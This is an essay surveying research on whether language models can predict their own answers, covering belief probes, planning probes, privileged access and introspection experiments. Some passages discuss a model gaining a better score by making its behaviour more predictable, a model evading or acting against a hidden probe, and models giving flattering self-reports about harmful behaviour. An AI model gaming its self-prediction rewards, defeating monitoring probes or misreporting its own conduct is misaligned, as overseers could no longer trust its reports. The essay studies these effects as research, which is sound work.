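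The default matters in Heitzig's main example too. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the consistent values are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Without a report, her chance of success is 0.4. The smallest set contains 0.1, nearby values up to about 0.26 and a few scattered points up to 0.4, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version, which must include every consistent value and gives the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

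That interval is of little use to a founder deciding whether to continue, because she can't tell from it whether the uncertainty comes from missing information or from the effect of the forecast. If she and her investors all act on 0.9, that prediction comes true, so the readers choose the outcome instead of the predictor. This seems right when the readers are the people affected, but it is less reassuring when a language model reads a set of predictions about its own answer, because the model can then select the outcome.

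A wide set is more useful to an operator who needs to know when not to rely on a single number. Heitzig suggests a safety filter could use the upper end of the range and defer the decision when the range is too wide. The designer still has to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, but can choose openly and in advance. Estimating f is harder because only the report that is made gets tested, but an operator with a copy of a language model can test other displays directly. Under Heitzig's two conditions, the interval version requires only one chain of numbers.

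### Rewarding a model for predicting itself

When a language model predicts its own answers, training can change those answers directly, so the model doesn't need to influence them through the prediction. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time and correctly predicts 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.24. If training makes it say yes 95% of the time and predict 0.95, the error falls to 0.0475. If it always says yes and predicts 1, the error is 0. The score improves even though the model has learned nothing about its original behaviour. The two-answer estimate from Boeken and colleagues would be 0 on average in all three cases, so it wouldn't reward the change.

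This calculation proves that a better score is available, and the theorems above describe a predictor that knows f and maximises its expected score. Training may push language models in this direction, but that is a conjecture, and the effect probably depends on the training method. If developers train a model to predict a fixed record of its past answers, the model gets no reward for becoming more predictable in future. The training may still change its answers as a side effect, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment. Reinforcement learning that compares new predictions with new answers rewards predictability directly.

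Studies of much smaller networks provide some evidence. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) trained image and text classifiers to predict their own internal states alongside their main task. The networks became less complex in every case, and the reduction was usually larger when self-prediction had more weight in training. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same pattern in agents rewarded for predicting the activations of their own inner layers. It proposes that this happens because simpler internal states are easier to predict. These networks predicted activations, not answers, so the results support the mechanism but don't show that it makes a language model's answers more uniform.

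Developers could test for this by saving a sample of the model's answers before self-prediction training. The trained model might predict its new answers well but predict the saved ones no better than it did before training. If its new answers also vary less, much of the improvement in its predictions probably came from changes in its behaviour.

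## What probes find in language models: beliefs, plans and signs of the answer

The previous sections mostly assumed that a model has a belief about its coming answer and that a probe can read it. Researchers have found many signs of later output in models' activations. A sign may help cause the output, or it may only be a by-product of whatever does, and as the first section showed, a probe's accuracy doesn't settle which. We need other standards to decide whether what a probe reads counts as a belief.

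### Four standards for a belief

Economists and decision theorists usually measure people's beliefs with bets or scoring rules. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that these methods don't work for language models, because a model can't receive the payment and may not care about it. (The same doubt applies to the earlier suggestion of using prizes to tell suspended judgment from a credence of 1/2.) On the other hand, researchers can see and change everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

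- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "p and q".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding the representation works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses the representation, in the way one uses a belief, to determine its output.

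A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and no standard is enough by itself. In an earlier test by Herrmann and Levinstein, probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained for accuracy were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, because properties other than truth also have it. For example, "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" under negation and rephrasing.

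Uniformity is mainly a practical requirement. It lets a researcher find a belief direction using subjects with known answers, then use that direction to read beliefs on subjects where the answers are unknown. Some evidence suggests that uniformity may not hold. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes as it should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are hard to design in general because the output also depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that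 aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but its output looks quite different from an honest model's.

These standards are hard to apply to self-predictions. The contrary model's belief about its own answer is always wrong, so it fails the standard of accuracy, even though the model relies on it completely. Herrmann and Levinstein only require accuracy on suitable questions, so a researcher could use claims about cities to find the belief direction and then read it for the claim "I will say yes". But this depends on uniformity, which researchers have tested only on subjects very different from self-predictions. Coherence is also an uncertain guide for claims like π, where Caie's criterion favours incoherent credences.

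### An argument from use

The standard of use suggests an argument that readings of self-predictions are never readings of an independent fact:

1. A representation is a belief only if it guides the model's output.
2. A belief about the model's own output that guides that output is part of its cause.
3. So the better a representation qualifies as a belief about the output, the less its reading is independent of the outcome.

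The first premise is partly a matter of definition. Many theories of belief don't mention internal representations, and someone could call an accurate estimate a belief even if the model never used it. Herrmann and Levinstein include use because they want beliefs to explain what a model does. The premise is reasonable for that purpose, but it is weaker than the argument needs because it only requires the model to use its beliefs in producing output generally. A particular belief doesn't have to influence every output.

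This matters for the second premise, which is true only if the belief guides the same output that it is about. Suppose someone asks a model what it would say if asked, in a separate conversation, whether chess is a sport. Its belief guides the self-report, but the answer comes from another run, which neither the belief nor the self-report affects. Within a single reply, the belief is harder to separate from the answer. A model that expects to conclude with "yes" may open with a point in favour of yes, and that sentence is then in the context when it reaches the conclusion.

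The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because only one of the four standards is about causes. A representation can become more belief-like by becoming more coherent, for example, without having any more influence on the answer.

"Independent" is also ambiguous. A useful forecast has to be correlated with the outcome, and a belief that helps produce the answer can be an excellent basis for a forecast. As the first section explained, a hidden probe can account for the belief's effect. The argument does show that such a belief isn't a report of something already settled without it, since a different belief might have led to a different answer.

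The feedback function f measures how much changing the belief changes the answer. Let b be the strength of the model's belief that it will say yes, and let f(b) be the chance that it does. Suppose a researcher can set b and then count how often the model says yes. If f(b) = 0.5 + 0.4b, raising b from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the chance of a yes from 0.58 to 0.78. A flat line would mean the model doesn't use the belief for this answer, and a falling line would mean it tends to act against the belief. So when a belief is about the model's own answer, the same experiment measures f and tests whether the model uses the belief.

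An extreme case shows why influence need not be worrying. At temperature zero, the scores after the final layer determine the next token, so a probe that reads them just before a one-word answer is always right, and the scores directly cause the answer. But it would be odd to call the scores a belief about the answer, since they are the last step in producing it. The argument is more interesting for readings taken earlier, when later layers or later text could still change the outcome.

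So an experiment is relevant to the argument mainly if it includes an intervention. Most available experiments are about claims other than "I will say yes", and several include no intervention.

### How context changes truth readings

Most probes for belief read whether a model represents a statement about the world as true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how other sentences in the context affect these readings. In one example, the context describes a picture as showing four children playing in water, and the statement to assess is that the children are wet. The researchers also negated the first sentence, replaced it with an unrelated one or random characters, or left it out.

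The readings did change with relevant information. For one probe on Llama-2-7B, the average reading for answers to school science questions was 0.50 without relevant facts. With the facts, it rose to 0.78 for answers they supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted.

However, irrelevant text had about as much effect. On average, random characters moved that probe's reading 1.04 times as far as the relevant facts did, and unrelated statements moved it 0.90 times as far. Training the probe on examples that included the facts lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The better probe classified 96% of the answers correctly, so a probe can be accurate and still respond strongly to text that has no bearing on the claim.

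This complicates any experiment in which a researcher shows a model a prediction and then reads its belief again. The reading might change because the model takes the prediction into account, or only because there is more text. A control group that receives an unrelated sentence of the same length would help separate the two effects.

Schouten and colleagues also found that, in the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions was much more sensitive than the base version to whether the context affirmed or denied a statement. They think this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own assessment. If so, putting "the model will answer yes" in the context may change a chat model's belief more than that of a model trained only to continue text.

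They also intervened on Llama-2-13B, moving the representation of a supporting fact towards "false" and then probing the statement it supported. As expected, the probe's reading fell, though by at most about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the represented truth of one sentence to assess another. But they measured only the probe's reading, so the experiment tests whether the model uses beliefs in inference and doesn't show whether they affect what it writes.

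### Probes with a third value

A probe trained only on true and false statements has to place every statement somewhere between the two, even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third category, "neither", for statements when the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its negation.

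To get statements that no model could have learned about, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three two-valued probes could abstain, but they often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The new method trains a separate probe for each of the three categories, looks at every token of the sentence instead of only the last, and turns the three scores into probabilities. It classified statements more accurately and worked better on subjects it hadn't been trained on.

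The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low reading for "true" is not the same as a high reading for "false". A researcher who wants the model's belief in a negation should measure it separately.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the activations just before the last part of a statement, such as the name of the country, and measured whether this changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one. On their standardised scale, shifting along the new probe's "true" direction had an effect of 0.44, against 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction like the one in the first section. Another two-valued probe reached 0.41 even though it carried over poorly to new subjects, so a direction can influence output without being a reliable guide to truth.

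The statement about Staakess falls in the third category, "neither", because the model has learned nothing about it, whereas Kripke's liar sentence lacks a truth value because of how it refers to itself, and more information wouldn't help. If both thresholds for support are above 1/2, a claim with a credence of exactly 1/2 also counts as "neither", even if the model knows everything relevant, as with a fair coin.

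A "neither" reading for "I will say yes" could mean that the model has no information about its answer, that it expects to answer at random, or that no prediction would be correct. It would still be a useful warning against treating a 0.5 from a two-valued probe as a credence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only simple statements about how two things are related, so we don't know how their probe responds to self-predictions.

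### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Researchers usually train truth probes with labels for what is true. But a model's own judgment mostly agrees with the truth on such data, so a probe might learn to read the judgment instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (July 2026), Lu separated the two by collecting cases in which they conflict.

Lu had four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, answer each question eight times, and paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer to the same question. The questions were about mathematics or about actors in films. Lu then asked each model whether it believed its answers were correct, and kept only the pairs that the model judged confidently. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking the model about it. The important cases were correct answers that the model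 rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

A probe for correctness should give the first group higher readings. Lu trained probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to give higher readings to the wrong answers that the model endorsed. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer that the model endorsed had a higher reading than a randomly chosen answer from the first group ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, depending on the model and the subjects.

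Lu then estimated one direction for the model's judgment and another for correctness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the judgment direction scored between 0.57 and 0.93 on the other subject. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, so it ranked correct answers below incorrect ones more often than not. The contrast remained after Lu adjusted for the length of the answers and the probability the model assigned to them.

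The result shows that an accuracy test can't establish whether a probe reads correctness or the model's judgment, because a probe that reads either one will pass where the two agree. The figures don't show how often this confusion matters in ordinary use, because Lu selected confident judgments on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

A probe trained to detect correct answers can instead pick up the model's judgment of whether an answer is correct. The model outputs that judgment later as "Yes" or "No", so the probe is then predicting the model's own next answer. Lu didn't intervene on the activations, and leaves open whether the direction reflects a check for errors or a commitment to what the model has just written.

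An earlier experiment on two of the same models did include an intervention. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied when a model takes back a wrong answer without being asked to check it. In one example, a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked a direct question like this. Across two sets of questions, the three models tested took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers.

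Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 unrelated examples with correct and incorrect answers, then applied them to the new answers. The probes predicted whether the model would retract an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. A low reading meant the model was likely to retract the answer. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes read a momentary belief, which can conflict with what the model would say about the same fact elsewhere.

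They then added or subtracted a difference-of-means direction at the last token of the answer. Pushing the belief towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, right or wrong, while pushing it towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. Part of the effect came through the text the models wrote after the answer. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time without the push. With the push towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there, and it often went on to write further facts, such as a birthplace, that could expose the mistake.

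This is good evidence that the belief meets the standard of use. It is less informative about how strongly the belief influences retraction in normal operation, because Yang and Jia searched for an intervention strength that worked well. Although the belief is about the answer already given, not the later retraction, the probe's reading of it predicts the retraction, and the intervention shows that the belief helps to cause it. The probe therefore reads part of the cause, as the argument from use would lead us to expect, and this improves the forecast.

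### Plans for later text

Other probes aim at later output directly. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, stored activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six attributes of the whole response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
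- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would be right

They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models, always at temperature zero. The probes did better than chance on all six attributes, and they still did when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Within each family of models, predictions of length and of the animal were better for larger models. (The models' own estimates of their response length were much worse than the probes'.)

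The researchers also probed for the animal and for correctness at later points in the response. Probe accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a broad plan, then more local word choice, then a phase in which the text so far makes the outcome clearer.

Dong and colleagues say that a model plans an attribute of its response if a probe on the prompt's activations can predict that attribute non-trivially. This criterion is weak because a probe may predict length by detecting the kind of question, even if the activations contain no estimate of length for the model to use. For example, one of their prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and anyone can guess that the response will be longer than the response to a request for a date. The researchers did no interventions to test whether the model uses what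 the probe detects, and they describe this causal question as a main challenge for future work.

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui drew the distinction more sharply. They call information about later text "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode it much better at one position than at others, and they call a position an active planning site only if changing the activations there redirects the output.

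They first trained linear probes on 1,000 passages of general text to predict the exact token that a model would produce a given number of steps later. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. This is consistent with the results of Dong and colleagues, because a model can contain information about the length or topic of a response without containing any about its eighth word. A different kind of probe or more training data might also have done better, so the failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

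Ma and Rui found a different result with rhyming couplets. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word far better than a probe predicted words the same distance ahead in general text. It also predicted the rhyming word better than probes on the first words of the new line.

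To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations with ones from a run in which the first line ended differently. For example, when they replaced the activations for "fright" with those for "fear", one model completed the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

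| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break to choose its rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, but around layer 30 this influence moved to the line break. The researchers traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word of the first line determined the rhyme throughout, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on the second line.

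A probe can forecast the rhyme in three of the largest models, but the feedback function for the rhyme represented at the line break is almost flat in two of them and steep in the third. A researcher with only a probe could easily have missed this difference. It fits the argument from use well, because the representation with the best claim to be a plan is the one that the outcome depends on. The outcome hardly depends on the other two representations, which are signs that the models hardly use.

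The evidence is narrow, since the replacements used only five pairs of prompts and one kind of verse. Ma and Rui also point out that information might influence the output only when a researcher inserts it, and not when the model writes undisturbed. It is also debatable whether a represented rhyme is a prediction. It could equally be called an intention, and Joyce and the followers of Ramsey disagree about whether a forming intention is a kind of belief.

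### Probes on another model's activations

A probe that reads a model's information about itself should outperform a probe on a different model given the same question. Philosophers call special knowledge of one's own states privileged access. For a language model, this means information about itself that an otherwise equally informed outside observer lacks.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, April 2026) tested for this by training probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question. One probe used the target's own activations. Others used a different model's activations on the same question, but their training labels still recorded whether the *target* was right. The main comparison used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics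 problems.

On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that predicted whether the outside model would be right was usually correct about the target too.

The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, the probe on the target's own activations was now better for every model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage on one set of trivia questions was between 0.015 and 0.034 on the ranking scale used in Lu's study, and it grew from the early layers to the later ones. On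 mathematics problems, the probe on the target's own activations had no advantage, and on one of the two sets the outside probes were often better.

A plausible explanation is that models have memorised different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The privileged access in this experiment is small and limited to one kind of question.

The outside model's activations have no effect on the target's answer, so a probe on them can predict whether that answer is correct only through causes that the two models share, such as the difficulty of the question. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on reading anything the target uses. The target may still use its own estimate of whether it will be correct, even if an outside model could make the same estimate. Ashuach and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the target's activations along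 the direction that predicts correctness, but they didn't run that test.

The same comparison would be useful for the six attributes in the study by Dong and colleagues. If another model's activations predicted response length equally well, the probe's success would be weak evidence that the model had planned that length.

### Returning the readings to the model

None of the experiments described so far gave the models their probe readings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (published in September 2026) gave the model its readings as scores, which it had to raise while repeating one fixed sentence. The scores came from a probe for one of three properties: whether the sentence was positive, whether it described acceptable behaviour, or whether it was true. The model wasn't told which property the probe measured.

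The experiment covered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, about 250 sentences for each property and five depths in the network. Each session lasted 50 turns. In one condition the score rose with the probe's reading, in a second it fell as the reading rose, and in a third it was a random number. If a model can control the reading, the reading should move in opposite directions in the first two conditions and show no consistent response to the third.

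For the first property, the researchers used neutral sentences so that the readings could move either way. At the middle layer, the readings became more positive over the session in all three conditions. Random scores had much the same effect as real ones, so most of the change was not due to the information in the score. The models' own verdicts on whether the sentence was positive moved the same way. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and properties.

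The random condition matters because, with only the first condition, rising readings would have looked like successful control. Schouten and colleagues found the same problem when unrelated sentences moved truth readings almost as far as relevant ones.

The negative result is limited because the probes were right about 73% of the time on average, so they might have missed some real changes in the activations. The researchers also didn't train the models on the task, and a model had only 50 scores from which to work out what to change.

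As noted earlier, a model could in principle compute a probe's reading for itself and act against it. The models in this experiment received the reading every turn and had a reason to change it, but showed no reliable ability to do so while their visible text stayed the same. A hidden probe's readings therefore look fairly safe from such interference, at least for models of this size without special training.

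A model might still respond to a reading about its own answer. The scores in the experiment were unexplained numbers, and the model could change them only through activations it had no instructions for controlling. A display with the words "the model will answer yes" is ordinary text, and the model can respond by answering no.

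## How well language models predict their own answers

A model can also predict its answers in words, without a probe. Researchers then ask the model the question and compare its answer with the prediction. A correct prediction doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, because almost anyone can predict how a chatbot will answer "What is the capital of France?" Most studies therefore test for privileged access by comparing the model's predictions with those of an outside model that has the same information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. Nearly all of these results are about predictions that could not affect the answer.

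### Hypothetical questions about single answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave models a hypothetical prompt and asked them to predict a property of their answer. For instance, a model had to predict the second character of its response if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, the researchers gave it only the list, at temperature zero. If it continued with "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". Models also had to predict whether they would answer with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked for a property because a model could predict its whole answer just by ignoring the hypothetical framing and responding to the prompt. The models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning first.

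Without special training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could learn this much from the examples alone. To test whether the first model used anything else, the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

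| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own answers better than the other model did, so the advantage doesn't come from one being more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

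In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after training it to predict its own answers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. This also changed its answers to prompts outside the new training data. Where an answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The predictions had partly followed the change, although no training example described what the new answers would be.

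Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. For a prompt that ends "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the second letter, "u". It would then be answering a question about itself by working on the original question, which is close to what philosophers call transparency. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since both depend on text that doesn't exist yet. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on less closely related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

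### Comparison with a near-identical model

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to comparing models as different as GPT-4o and Llama. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its statements may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to that behaviour. They would also fit a similar model's behaviour fairly well. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model almost identical to the one being tested.

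Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including copies of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated which sentence the model gave a higher probability, and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better, using eight different prompts. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

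When models judged which sentences were grammatical, one model's judgments tracked another's probabilities more closely the more similar the two models were. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than expected from similarity alone. Within each model, judgments and probabilities agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even though both usually picked the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, on predicting words, also gave no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities.

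This result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and the models in the earlier study also did poorly before training. But it weakens the inference from the table above. A stronger test would train a model and its near-twin on the same record of the model's behaviour. Until someone runs that test, the experiment with changed behaviour is the better evidence for privileged access, because similarity between models explains its result less easily.

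### Predicting behaviour across many situations

Developers usually care more about how often a model will do something harmful than about the second letter of its answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models to predict such rates on nine behavioural evaluations. One of these measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

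| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, with the same questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, with the same questions, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |

The last figure is high partly because averaging several predictions removes noise. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions, which correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. Frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge. Asking about "you" reliably made the answers more flattering. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

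Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its predictions of rates across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that when a model processes one prompt, its activations contain information about the answer, so training only has to connect this information to the self-report. But no single run represents a rate across hundreds of prompts. This hypothesis fits the idea of self-simulation well.

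After the same training, Llama's self-reports scored better on a benchmark for discrimination, but essentially all of the gain came from Llama's behaviour becoming more typical of other models. This is some evidence for the worry in the section on rewards that models may score better by becoming easier to predict. Binder and colleagues had checked for a related effect by choosing prompts on which the answers were about equally varied before and after training, and their results held.

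### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, including whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple maths problem whose answer was 623. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would make no difference, but when the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

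Raw accuracy can be misleading. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on the overall frequencies. By this measure, current models have some skill, but they make odd errors. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one task would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, mainly because it expected to use "max", but only one of its five samples did.

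Reinforcement learning improved the overall score in all three model families tested. To see whether the models had learned about themselves, Zeng and colleagues had Llama and Qwen models predict each other's behaviour. The Qwen model could outperform Llama at predicting Llama's answers. However, a different pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would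 change the model's description.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on about 24,000 questions about its own behaviour, and on the same number about the other model's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on these models and only read the conversation, did about as well as the models trained on their own behaviour. Three interpretability tools that read the model's activations didn't help an outside predictor do better than it did from the conversation alone, usually because their output mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them.

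The result is puzzling because Belinda Li and co-workers had found privileged access in the same two models, in an experiment where the edit removed a hint planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had found no such access with planted hints in GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Another possibility is that a model has to learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from any private information. That takes little data when every edit is a hint, but perhaps more than 24,000 examples when the edits are varied.

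### Explanations that help others predict the model

A model's explanation of an answer also implies predictions about related answers. If a model says a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, it should be less likely to say so about a younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help other models predict the answers of 18 models. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieves:

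$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a model's explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. It also fell in the other four families, by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points, even when the models from other families were stronger. So models explain themselves better than other models explain them, but explanations from other models still produce roughly nine tenths of the gain.

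Even this small advantage might not require privileged access to the reasoning behind a particular answer. A model that generally gives age a lot of weight will probably mention age in its explanations, even if it can't inspect how it reached that answer. The comparison with near-twins would help test this too. Some models could also draw on their own written reasoning, although the Gemma models had none and still showed an advantage of 1.7 points.

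Although explanations improved predictions on average, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it wouldn't take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

### Reports about internal states

Some researchers ask models about their present state instead of a future answer. For example, they ask about the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the program picks tokens. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that Song and co-workers later found that an outside model could infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the sentence. The model's self-reports also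 followed misleading cues, and it generally reported a low temperature after a request for a "factual" sentence.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2025. He added a vector for a concept to Claude models' activations and asked whether they detected an injected "thought". The models detected some injections and rarely reported one when there was none. The prompt doesn't reveal the injection, so the report must depend on the activations.

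Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this experiment tests privileged access, but they think introspection also requires "second-order" computation. The model must represent something about its own representations, such as the fact that someone has altered them. Detecting that something is unusual isn't enough. To separate the two, they added trials with unaltered activations and a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. The models couldn't tell these trials from real injections even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer.

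Singh and colleagues also re-examined the neurofeedback task from the first section, in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that used only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models had probably learned to classify sentences, which doesn't require access to their own states.

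### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as privileged access. For Binder and colleagues, a model has privileged access if it reports a fact about itself that a stronger outside model with the same training data doesn't, so self-simulation qualifies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly focuses on whether a model can use internal information that others can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Song and co-workers propose a stricter standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. An operator with a copy of the model could run the original prompt at temperature zero, using about as much computation as asking for a self-prediction, and would almost always get the right answer. If that method counts as available, an accuracy of 49% isn't impressive. Singh and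 colleagues also require second-order computation, which self-simulation needn't involve.

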